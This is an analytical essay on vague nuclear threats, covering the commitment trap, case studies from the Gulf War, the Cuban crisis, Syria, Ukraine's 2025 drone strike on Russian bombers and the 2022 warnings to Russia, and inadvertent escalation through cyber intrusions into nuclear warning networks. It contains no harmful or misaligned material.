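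The recordings show that Saddam took the danger of nuclear attack seriously, but he did so before Bush or Baker had threatened him. Iddon, in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, quotes him telling advisers, a month before he invaded Kuwait, that the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard". The Washington Institute adds that Iraq thought a nuclear strike possible even if it did not use its own unconventional weapons, and rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on captured records, describes such preparations as a hedge in case Iraqi leaders misjudged the American threshold.

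The case is reasonable evidence that an adversary can fear a nuclear response that the other side's president has already ruled out, but poor evidence that vague wording created the fear. Even when there was no letter to interpret, Saddam knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and had used them in 1945.

The 1991 Gulf War may have made later vague nuclear threats harder to believe. Bush, Scowcroft and Baker all revealed in their memoirs that the administration had not intended to use nuclear weapons. Sagan expects future presidents to respond by making more explicit threats, so that adversaries do not assume they are bluffing again.

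### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation, called Spiderweb, used 117 drones and had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. The SBU hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried to places near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew to the bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

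People planned the attack on the bombers and did much of the flying. Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and autopilot software kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. The SBU said that some drones lost their connection and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically at the chosen target. It did not say how many drones did this.

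Ukraine and Russia gave very different accounts of the damage. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it had hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, and put the damage at $7 billion. Russia's defense ministry said several aircraft had caught fire at bases in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, and that its forces had repelled attacks in three other regions. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov later said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them.

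US officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Independent analysts who studied satellite images and video identified roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. The Ukrainian figure may be higher partly because it counts every aircraft hit, however lightly. Even by the lower estimates, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds either type of bomber.

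The attack arguably met the condition in Russia's 2024 doctrine on action against critical military sites. Tu-95s can carry nuclear cruise missiles and are part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. But the condition also requires that the loss of the site would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit, so it could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. Russian officials could have emphasized the bombers to invoke the condition or pointed to the submarines to avoid it.

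The condition on massive air attacks fits less well, because it applies to drones that fly across Russia's border. These drones crossed the border in trucks and took off inside Russia, so the attack fell outside the literal wording even though it involved more than a hundred drones.

Two other provisions could have supported a Russian threat. Moscow could have called the operation a joint attack by Ukraine and its nuclear-armed backers, but the White House said Trump had not known about it in advance, which made that claim harder to sustain. Moscow could also have described the attack as a critical threat to Russian sovereignty, but this would have been hard to justify for a raid in which the defense ministry reported no casualties.

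Russia responded with conventional weapons. Ukrainian and Russian negotiators met in Istanbul as planned the day after the SBU's operation. On June 4 Trump said that Putin had told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond. On the night of June 5–6, Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and its defense ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". It is hard to tell how much of the bombardment was retaliation, because Russia had also launched more than 470 drones on the night before the operation.

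### Reading Russia's restraint

Many commentators concluded that the attack had exposed Russia's nuclear threats as empty. But the absence of a nuclear response would also be expected if Russia were willing to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks and did not consider this one serious enough.

Suppose that before June 1 an observer thought there was a 40% chance that Russia would never use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack, a 40% chance that it would do so only for something worse than losing a dozen bombers, and a 20% chance that its threshold was low enough to include such a loss. If a low threshold made nuclear retaliation certain, Russia's restraint would rule out a low threshold. The observer should then give a 50% chance each to an empty threat and a higher threshold. The observer is now more confident that the threat is empty, but has no more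 reason than before to prefer that explanation to a higher threshold.

Even the low threshold remains possible if Russia might have chosen not to act on it, as its doctrine allows. If a low threshold would have meant a 30% chance of retaliation, Russia's restraint should reduce the observer's belief in that threshold only from 20% to about 15%. A planner who took the attack as proof that similar attacks were safe would be concluding far too much from one outcome.

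Russia also had reasons for restraint that were unrelated to where its nuclear threshold lay. Nuclear use would have alarmed China and India, which buy Russian oil and had spoken against nuclear threats, and might have brought the United States directly into the war. It also would not have restored the lost bombers. Similar reasons would apply to many other non-nuclear attacks, which somewhat supports the view that the threat was weak across a wide range of attacks. But these reasons might matter less to Russian leaders who believed they were about to lose their ability to retaliate or their hold on power.

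In 1991 Iraq burned the oil fields that Bush had named, and in 2025 Ukraine attacked aircraft that Russia's doctrine arguably protected. These cases refute a simple version of the argument for vagueness, which holds that an adversary will avoid any act that a nuclear threat might cover. They also show that a government can keep the option of nuclear retaliation open and then not use it when such an act occurs.

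These two cases cannot show how often vague threats work. A successful threat leaves no attack to study, so failures will always be easier to find. Neither case shows how the adversary would have responded to a clear threat, such as a Gulf War letter that promised nuclear retaliation for gas alone. Both also took place during or on the eve of a major war, when the adversary already expected heavy bombing and had less to lose. A government considering a cyberattack in peacetime would risk much more by provoking any military response.

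The evidence about Russia is also much thinner than the evidence about Iraq. Historians can compare the claims of Iraqi officials with what Saddam told his advisers because US forces captured recordings of those conversations after the 2003 invasion. There is no comparable public record of what Putin and his generals discussed in June 2025, so outsiders do not know whether they considered a nuclear response.

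## The commitment trap

A commitment trap occurs when a past threat pushes a leader into retaliation that he or she would otherwise reject. If an attack comes despite the threat, the leader may think that nuclear retaliation would do more harm than good, but may also fear that nobody will believe the country again if it holds back. Sagan set out the idea in 2000 as his main objection to calculated ambiguity.

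### How a threat binds the state that makes it

Sagan writes that a threat "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment". In this account, a president's threat makes nuclear retaliation more believable by making it more damaging to do nothing. If the adversary attacks anyway, the president still has to weigh that damage when deciding how to respond, and it counts in favor of nuclear use.

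The same threat therefore makes an attack less likely, but makes nuclear retaliation more likely if an attack happens. This would be harmless if threats always worked, but Sagan describes several ways even a believable one can fail. It may come after the adversary has decided to attack. The adversary may think its attack is too small to provoke a nuclear response, or expect not to be identified. A third country may stage the attack so that someone else gets the blame, or a commander may use the weapons without orders or after a false alarm.

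A simple condition shows when a leader is in the trap. Let *H* be the net harm of nuclear retaliation compared with the best other response, as the leader judges it and leaving reputation aside. Let *R* be the reputational cost of not using nuclear weapons. The leader retaliates against his or her own preference if

*R > H > 0*

If *H* is negative, the leader would have retaliated without any threat. If *H* is greater than *R*, the leader accepts the damage to the country's reputation and responds in some other way. If a threat raises *R* from 1 to 5, it changes the decision only after attacks for which *H* is between 1 and 5.

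The commitment trap is a danger mainly after attacks of intermediate severity, when a president could decide either way about nuclear retaliation and a belief that the country had committed itself could "tip the balance". Nuclear retaliation for a very small chemical or biological attack would be too excessive to justify for the sake of reputation, and Sagan thinks it unlikely that any president would order it. If an engineered disease had killed a million people, a president might want to retaliate regardless of earlier statements.

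The condition also assumes that leaders know what they prefer. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) cites research suggesting that people sometimes discover their preferences only by making a choice. A president who has never seriously considered a nuclear response to a cyberattack may not have a firm estimate of *H*, so earlier statements could influence the decision more than they should.

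### Kennedy's warnings about Cuba

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so there is no direct evidence of how often the trap would lead to nuclear use. Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On September 4, 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. On September 13 he said the United States "would act" if Cuba gained the ability to attack it. He did not specify the response in either warning.

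US intelligence found Soviet missiles on the island in October. Recordings of the meetings that followed show that Kennedy regretted his warnings. "Last month I should have said that we don't care", he told his advisers, but because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. Kennedy agreed with General Maxwell Taylor's argument that American strength in Berlin and elsewhere depended on credibility, which the United States would lose by not responding in Cuba.

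Kennedy's staff drafted a speech announcing an air attack that he never ordered. In it, he would have said that he had acted "reluctantly" and partly to show the Soviet Union that the United States "means what it says".

The recordings are good evidence that a president can feel bound by a warning that did not specify a response, but weaker evidence that such a warning forces a president into the most violent option. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and then a settlement, in which the Soviet Union removed the missiles in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a private promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He also had reasons to oppose the missiles that were unrelated to his September statements.

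During the crisis Kennedy made a much more dangerous commitment. On October 22 he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring "a full retaliatory response". He made no exception for an accidental launch.

### Fewer attacks but more nuclear use

A threat lowers the chance of attack but raises the chance of retaliation if an attack occurs, so its overall effect on nuclear risk depends on the size of each change. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

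| | Chance of attack | Chance of nuclear response to an attack | Overall chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a threat | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| With a threat | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

In this example, the threat halves the chance of attack but triples the chance of nuclear use. If an attack would bring a nuclear response 30% of the time, the threat lowers nuclear risk only if it cuts the chance of attack below about 1.7%. In general, a threat must reduce the chance of attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear response to an attack. Here, the threat raises the chance of a nuclear response by a factor of six.

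A government might still accept this trade-off. In 100 such situations, the threat would prevent five attacks on average and cause one additional nuclear response. That is worthwhile if a nuclear response does less than five times as much harm as an attack. The government would have to include long-term harm. Sagan expects that American nuclear use would lead many other countries to reconsider their decision not to build nuclear weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, Rajiv Gandhi, the leader of India's Congress Party, publicly supported for the first time testing and deploying Indian nuclear weapons if the United States used its own.

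The result depends most on the 30% figure. If the threat raised the chance of a nuclear response only from 5% to 8%, the overall chance of nuclear use would fall to 0.4%, and the threat would reduce both dangers. Sagan shows that a threat can increase nuclear risk, but whether a vague one does depends on how strongly it binds a president.

Nuclear threats may also prevent fewer attacks than they appear to, because fear of a nuclear strike can make an accidental attack more likely. A leader who thinks a strike might destroy the capital has a reason to let officers elsewhere use chemical or biological weapons without further orders. Saddam Hussein told visiting US senators in April 1990 that his commanders had instructions to attack Israel with such weapons if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and no order came from above.

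Officers with instructions like these could easily make a mistake in a conventional war. On January 28, 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Ten days later, a British commando saw another large conventional explosion and reportedly announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". In the example above, suppose the threat reduced the chance of a deliberate attack from 10% to 1% but added a 1% chance of an accidental one. The overall chance of nuclear use would be 0.6%, still slightly higher than without the threat.

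### Whether vague wording avoids the trap

Vagueness is supposed to prevent the commitment trap. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US nuclear strategists want a threat to be clear enough to discourage an attack but vague enough to keep a president's options open if one happens. If that works, the president benefits from an adversary's uncertainty without being bound to a particular response.

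Sagan's *The Case for No First Use* (2009) repeated his warning about the commitment trap, and the French strategist Bruno Tertrais disputed it. In a reply quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009), Tertrais asked how a trap could exist when there was "no promise of a guaranteed nuclear response". He also could not believe that an American president would treat reputation as a reason for the most dramatic military decision by a Western leader since 1945.

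Sagan did not address these points in his 2009 rejoinder, according to the Center, but his 2000 essay already contained an answer. He argued that the United States "cannot have it both ways". A nuclear threat is credible only to the extent that foreign leaders expect the president to feel compelled to carry it out. If the wording really leaves the president free to choose, it adds little to the fear that the arsenal's existence already creates. He also argued that officials do not keep to the agreed wording. A president who thinks that allies and adversaries have heard a promise may feel bound by it, even if nobody in the government meant to make one.

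The Center agrees with Sagan and points out a tension in Tertrais's position. Tertrais opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first partly because allies might then doubt American protection and build their own weapons. If reputation with allies matters enough to determine doctrine, a president might also consider it when responding to a chemical attack on Japan.

The deterrent effect depends on whether the adversary expects retaliation, while the trap depends on whether the president thinks restraint would be too damaging. The two therefore need not grow together, though Sagan's first answer assumes they do. In 1991 Iraqi leaders feared a nuclear response that President Bush had already ruled out, so he had some chance of deterring them without being trapped. A threat can also trap a president without deterring the adversary. The Soviet Union had decided to send missiles to Cuba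 well before Kennedy's September warnings, so the warnings came too late to deter it but still weighed on him in October.

Survey evidence gives Tertrais some support. In *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) designed the experiment about a North Korean attack on Okinawa to test Sagan's argument. They found no evidence of a trap after a vague threat, since respondents did not punish a president who responded with conventional weapons. Neither a vague nor an explicit threat made respondents more likely to favor nuclear use.

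These results fit an objection that the political scientist Susan Martin raised in 2001. She argued that a country damages its reputation by failing to punish an attacker, but not by using a different weapon from the one it hinted at. On this view, a heavy conventional bombardment would satisfy a promise of an "absolutely overwhelming" response, and *R* would be close to zero for a president who rejected only the nuclear option.

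The commitment trap may also be weaker when the stakes are very high. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the opposite kind of commitment, a promise not to exploit an advantage, and concludes that ordinary audience costs may be too small to make it credible when the possible gains seem enormous. Similarly, a country that retaliates with nuclear weapons could lose its alliances or its cities, so the embarrassment of backing down may be too small to force it to retaliate.

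But the experiment measured the American public's reactions, and presidents also worry about allies and adversaries. A president may also act on a mistaken belief that voters will punish restraint. The evidence is strongest against a trap that works through actual public opinion, and much weaker against the kind Kennedy described, in which a leader worries about how foreign governments will interpret inaction.

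### Obama's red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, a reporter asked President Obama whether he envisioned using the US military in Syria, if only to keep its chemical weapons safe. About a month earlier, according to the Arms Control Association, a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman had made remarks that many took as the country's first confirmation that it had such weapons.

Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement "at this point". According to the White House transcript, he then said that a red line for the United States would be crossed if "we start seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He added, "That would change my calculus." When the reporter followed up, Obama said there would be "enormous consequences" and that his administration had prepared a range of contingency plans.

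Despite the term "red line", almost every part of this statement was vague. Obama did not say how many weapons made "a whole bunch" or what the consequences would be, and he included moving the weapons as well as using them. Taken literally, saying that his calculus would change committed him only to reconsider.

Within a day, news outlets made the remark sound firmer. Democracy Now! presented a change of calculation as a threat of force in its headline, *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012). In *Obama Draws Assad a "Red Line"*, published by the Russian outlet Pravda.ru, Chistenkaya (2012) reported that the use or transport of chemical weapons would be "grounds for military intervention". The Los Angeles Times used a milder headline, *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012).

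The administration then simplified the red line. In April 2013 the White House wrote to senators that Syria had probably used sarin on a small scale, and that Obama had made clear that using chemical weapons was a red line. The letter did not repeat the phrase "a whole bunch". In June the administration concluded with greater confidence that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the Syrian opposition more military support.

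On August 21, 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin into suburbs of Damascus. The US government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were much lower. On August 29, the British Parliament voted against taking part in a military strike. Two days later, Obama announced he had decided on a strike but would first ask Congress for approval.

At a press conference in Stockholm on September 4, Obama tried to share responsibility for the commitment. SermonAudio's *Obama's Surprise Press Conference Statement* quotes him as saying, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." He was referring to the treaty banning chemical weapons. Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013) quotes him as saying that "my credibility is not on the line" and that the credibility of the international community, America and Congress was at stake.

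Congress seemed likely to refuse. On September 9 Secretary of State John Kerry suggested, apparently without planning to, that Syria could avoid a strike by surrendering its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea and agreed on a plan with the United States on September 14. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 international teams had removed about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 its forces killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

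The case supports Sagan's claim that other people can treat loose words as a commitment. It also gives some support to his claim about pressure, since Obama was reluctant to enter the war but announced that he had decided to attack. But the killing of so many civilians was itself a reason to respond, and nobody can tell how much Obama's 2012 remark added. A leader can also retaliate without having set a red line himself. In April 2017 President Trump, who had urged Obama not to strike in 2013, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

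The outcome supports Tertrais. A limited missile strike would have been far less dangerous than nuclear use, so *H* was relatively low, yet Obama's commitment still did not make him carry out the strike. The same reputational cost is very unlikely to have pushed him into using a nuclear weapon.

This conclusion is less secure for other attacks. Obama could bargain over a stockpile that Syria still held, and the resulting disarmament deal reduced *R* because he could argue that his threat had achieved something. After a cyberattack that has already done its damage, the attacker may have no comparable concession to make.

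### Warnings to Russia in 2022

In September 2022, US officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The Biden administration specified that nuclear use would trigger a US response, and national security adviser Jake Sullivan warned on television of "catastrophic" consequences. Young (2022), in *Putin’s Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap*, writes that Sullivan and Biden deliberately avoided saying what the United States would do. According to press reports and officials Young spoke to, Biden very much wanted to avoid a nuclear response.

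Some Pentagon officials told reporters anonymously that they were not sure this would deter President Putin, and one wanted a "blunt hammer". Young, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposed making the threat explicitly nuclear. He argues that if Russia had used a nuclear weapon after such a threat, Biden would have had to use one too or lose the ability to make believable threats.

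The administration's wording left more room. By Martin's reasoning, Biden could have kept his word by destroying Russian forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons. But economic sanctions alone would hardly have counted as catastrophic, so the warning may have made it harder for him to avoid fighting Russia directly. A vague threat can thus increase nuclear risk without committing a leader to nuclear use, because a conventional war between nuclear powers could escalate.

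European officials soon began to specify what Washington had left vague. In October Macron ruled out a French nuclear response to a strike on Ukraine. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said the response would be non-nuclear but powerful enough to annihilate the Russian army. Neither man could commit the United States, but a weaker American response would have looked like a retreat to anyone who had believed Borrell.

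Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so the crisis did not test whether Biden was trapped. A secret war game from 2016 suggests that his advisers might have disagreed about using nuclear weapons. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan, 2023) describes the game, in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO air base in the Baltic states. One group of Obama administration officials ordered a conventional strike on Russian forces. Another preferred to use nuclear weapons against military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. When advisers disagree this much about the merits of nuclear use, concern about the credibility of an earlier threat could settle the matter.

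### From vague statement to perceived promise

When reporters shorten a statement of doctrine, they usually cut the qualifications first. In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, told a group of journalists that under US policy "nuclear weapons will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. He misstated the policy, which left the response open. Habiger later tried to describe the policy accurately, but according to Sagan, the press repeated only his first version.

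Officials also change the policy when they explain it. Perry's written statement of March 1996 followed the agreed wording, but in his spoken testimony the same day he said the ability to retaliate with conventional weapons was "no longer a necessary element" in countering chemical weapons. He apparently misspoke, but his words implied that the United States would rely on nuclear weapons alone. In November 1998 an unnamed senior official said the United States would "obliterate Iraq" if Saddam tried to use weapons of mass destruction, which suggested it might strike before he succeeded. Sagan notes that such remarks may be slips, personal attempts to test a reaction, or efforts to push the government towards a firmer policy.

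Even an official who repeats the formula exactly can seem to commit to more than it says. On April 18, 2006, a reporter asked President George W. Bush whether the options he was keeping open against Iran's nuclear program included a nuclear strike. Bush gave the standard answer, "All options are on the table," but after that question it sounded like a yes. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations protested what he called "a tacit confirmation" that Washington was considering nuclear attacks. Arms Control Wonk's *Sagan on No First Use* (2009) concludes from such episodes that, in practice, calculated ambiguity becomes "the clumsy brandishing of nuclear weapons".

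Allies can turn a limited commitment into a larger one by relying on it. The political scientist Adam Kuź, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls this the Corcyra Dilemma. In 433 BCE Athens refused a full alliance with the island state of Corcyra and sent only ten ships to protect it, with restrictive orders. When Corinth's fleet attacked, the Athenians found it hard to stay out of the fighting. Kuź argues that an attack on Taiwan could have a similar effect on the United States, because Japan and the Philippines would judge American reliability by its response. Staying out could become much harder after an attack, even though nobody had changed the commitment.

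This does not always happen. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, President Eisenhower said that the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu had no strategic value, but that earlier American decisions had created a psychological and political problem. The United States helped resupply the islands and avoided a war. Kuź attributes this to visible military preparations, which gave China reason to think continued pressure would be dangerous.

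Military planning can affect a president's decision even if the public and allies expect nothing. According to Sagan, military officers read public doctrine to make sense of the classified plans they have to write. In 2005 the Joint Chiefs of Staff released a draft doctrine that quoted the Bush administration's policy documents at length and listed circumstances in which commanders might ask the president to approve nuclear use. These included an adversary "intending to use weapons of mass destruction", an adversary with potentially overwhelming conventional forces, and a wish to end a war quickly on American terms.

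Sixteen members of Congress objected, and the Pentagon canceled the publication. Sagan could not establish whether the Pentagon also changed the planning assumptions. Such a plan gives the president a ready nuclear option, though it does not increase the damage that restraint would do to reputation. If nobody has prepared an equally strong conventional option, *H* will look smaller than it should.

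### When the technology has no name

A leader who does not want to act on a clause about unnamed technologies can simply say that it did not cover the attack. Under Britain's clause, a prime minister could even more easily announce a review of the assurance and take months over it. These options would probably be enough to avoid retaliating for an attack that causes mainly economic damage.

A vague threat makes restraint harder to justify as the damage from an attack grows, because its wording does not exclude any kind of attack. A leader with a closed list of triggers can show critics that a new kind of attack is not on it, but one whose doctrine refers to "strategic" effects or a "comparable impact" has to argue that the attack was not serious enough, possibly while rescue workers are still recovering bodies.

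In a hypothetical scenario, a cyberattack kills 3,000 people in an allied country. Nobody in Washington has decided that such an attack should bring nuclear retaliation, but newspapers have reported for years that it might, and an official once confirmed that nuclear weapons were among the options. The ally has relied on those reports and asks what the United States will do. Planners have prepared a nuclear strike because they thought the doctrine required one to be available. By the time the president considers how to respond, holding back would already look like breaking a promise.

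The first steps in this sequence have already happened. In 2018, when reporters asked whether a cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, the Pentagon's policy chief left the possibility open. In 2021, British newspapers linked Trident to hacking. Sagan notes that when the 2022 US review referred to non-nuclear capabilities causing "strategic-level damage", many people took this to mean cyber or biological attacks.

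Leaving the technology unnamed also weakens the deterrence that is supposed to justify the risk. An attacker that does not realize the clause could apply to its weapon will not be deterred by it, but the president may still feel bound by the clause after the attack. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the clause reduces the chance of an attack from 10% to 9% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to an attack from 5% to 10%. The overall chance of nuclear use then rises from 0.5% to 0.9%.

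The time available to decide would matter as much as the wording. Obama had more than three weeks between the sarin attack and the agreement with Russia, and used them to find an alternative to a strike. Investigators might need at least as long to establish who carried out a cyberattack on a power grid, which would give a president time to prepare a conventional response and explain it to allies. An attack that disabled early-warning satellites could leave only hours or minutes, because the president would have to consider whether missiles were already on their way.

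## Crossing an unstated threshold by mistake

An adversary that does not know where a threshold is may cross it by mistake. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a threshold. The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in the 1980s while studying how a conventional war in Europe could turn nuclear. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes his description of such nuclear use as "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war".

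A leader who fires a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a war escalates deliberately. If a missile launches because a crew misunderstood an order or a safety device failed, the escalation is accidental, because nobody chose to use nuclear weapons. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but doesn't know what the act will mean to its enemy. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots, and the enemy might respond with a nuclear weapon because it also uses that radar to detect nuclear missiles.

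Posen's concern is still current. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) reports that specialists increasingly agree that a nuclear war would most likely begin as a local or regional conventional war.

### Equipment with two jobs

Such mistakes are easier to make when the same equipment serves nuclear and conventional forces. A Carnegie Endowment volume calls this entanglement. The term covers missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their control systems.

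James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has focused on the satellites, radars and communications that make up nuclear command and control. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, he writes that the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s. The same satellites now also alert the defenses that shoot down conventional missiles.

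US warning satellites detect conventional as well as nuclear missile launches, which gives an enemy an ordinary military reason to attack them. If China fired conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific, more would get through if the satellites could not detect the launches. But Washington would also lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack. War on the Rocks points out that a nuclear response to attacks on warning systems would have some logic if the systems had only a nuclear purpose, because an enemy would have little reason to attack them except to prepare a nuclear strike. Since they also have a conventional role, an attack on them is not a reliable sign that a nuclear strike is coming.

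Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Weapons that can reach command systems are improving. The United States, and probably China and Russia, rely more on command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States cut costs after the Cold War by keeping fewer backups. And all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an opponent's command systems.

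A new weapon can also turn a purely nuclear system into a conventional target. Long-range gliding missiles fly too low for most early-warning radars to track, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed such missiles with conventional warheads, it would gain a reason to attack Russian early-warning satellites that may previously have had no role in conventional war.

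In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes several ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear use. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces may feel pressure to use them early, a problem known as crisis instability. Even a state that is confident its forces would survive could mistake an attack on its sensors for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". It might also worry that it was about to lose the information it needs to destroy enemy missiles before they launch. Acton doubts that the United States could protect itself much by attacking Russian or Chinese nuclear forces, but its leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option.

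### An intrusion into a warning network

Cyber operations add to these problems because the defender may not know what kind of act it faces. In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war over an island. The defender has satellites that detect missile launches. A ground station processes the satellite data and sends it both to missile defense crews near the island and to the leaders who would order nuclear retaliation.

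Months before the war, the other state's intelligence service put software on a computer at the ground station. It wanted to know how quickly the defender detects a launch, so that its own conventional missiles could get past the defenses. It also wanted, for purely defensive reasons, to watch for signs that the defender was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Acton (2020) notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that access to an opponent's network may allow continuous monitoring, whereas no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place all the time.

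On the fifth day of the war, the defender's technicians find an unfamiliar program on a machine that handles missile warnings, and records of data leaving the network. These could be signs of spying or of preparation for sabotage, since a saboteur first has to get in and learn how the system works. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) write in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that a network's operator often cannot tell the two apart.

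The technicians can examine the code, but this takes time. Acton writes that even if they find that the program can only copy files, the intruder may be able to use the same security flaw to install something destructive. They cannot rule that out until they have found and repaired the flaw. The defender also has to work out who is responsible, which may take even longer.

Suppose the operators of a ground station know about an intruder, and a display goes blank for four minutes because of an old power supply. They suspect the intruder. Acton thinks this is a natural mistake, especially if the operators would otherwise be blamed for the breakdown. A display that showed nothing wrong would not reassure them much either, because a well-designed attack can look like a malfunction or feed them false data.

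According to Russia Matters, American and Russian warning officers normally guard against errors by looking for signs of a launch on both satellites and radar before they treat a warning as convincing. The defender's officers now distrust the satellites. If the radar shows something that the satellites do not, the officers cannot tell whether the radar is wrong or the intruder has hidden a launch.

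The defender's leaders can take precautions without being sure that a nuclear attack is coming. They send submarines to sea, move mobile missiles out of their bases and warn the enemy not to interfere with their nuclear forces. The intruder does not know that the defender has found its software. It sees only that its opponent has begun preparing nuclear weapons in a war that was conventional the day before, so it tries to collect more information, possibly from the same network.

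Something similar could happen even if no one tried to enter a nuclear network. Software aimed at an air defense system could spread to a connected machine that also serves nuclear forces. Physically separating networks reduces this risk but does not remove it. Acton observes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and these could connect the networks.

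The ground station is a more dangerous target than any one satellite. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that a modern network has so many sensors that disabling one does little, and that software can often detect false data from a single sensor by comparing it with data from the others. Fewer centers combine the data, and many of them serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Schneider considers attacks that corrupt a center's data more dangerous than attacks that only shut it down, because operators may no longer trust anything they see.

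### How an undefined trigger worsens both guesses

Neither the 2018 American text nor Russia's doctrine makes clear whether copying data from a nuclear command system counts as a trigger for nuclear use. The intruder in this example could read either text and reasonably conclude that it does not cover spying on a ground station used for missile defense. The intruder might also reason that no government would consider nuclear war over stolen data.

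The defender's officials know that they have threatened a nuclear response to attacks on warning systems, and they know what the ground station does. They can easily believe that the intruder also knew both things and went ahead anyway, which would suggest that it was willing to risk nuclear war.

Suppose the defender sees a 2% chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and thinks a state preparing one would break into the warning network 90% of the time. If states at war also break into such networks 30% of the time for ordinary reasons, finding the enemy's software there should raise the defender's estimate to about 6%.

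Suppose instead that the defender believes its threat has deterred all but three in a hundred of those with an ordinary reason to intrude. The same discovery then raises its estimate of the danger to 38%. If the intruder never realized that the threat applied to spying, the correct estimate was 6%, and the defender's is more than six times too high.

A clear rule that both sides understood would make ordinary intrusions much rarer, but any intrusion that still occurred, for example because software had spread by itself, would look as alarming as in the second calculation. A government that wanted fewer false alarms would have to weigh the smaller number of intrusions against the stronger reaction to each.

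The threat may also influence the defender's response. Acton argues that, given the American threat, a misinterpreted warning might lead Washington to use nuclear weapons. He thinks a public statement could still help by alerting adversaries to the danger. But in his 2019 essay he calls the 2018 threat disproportionate and fears that foreign governments will dismiss it as "bluster", in which case they would learn little about which systems to avoid.

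### A wargame with 580 players

The largest experiment on this subject suggests that people who learn of a weakness in their own nuclear command system do not rush to use nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, online and at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. The players included military officers, officials, academics and people from private companies. About 71% were American, and 56% described themselves as senior professionals.

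Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, a rival of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, the rival invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 actions, and then each player answered survey questions individually.

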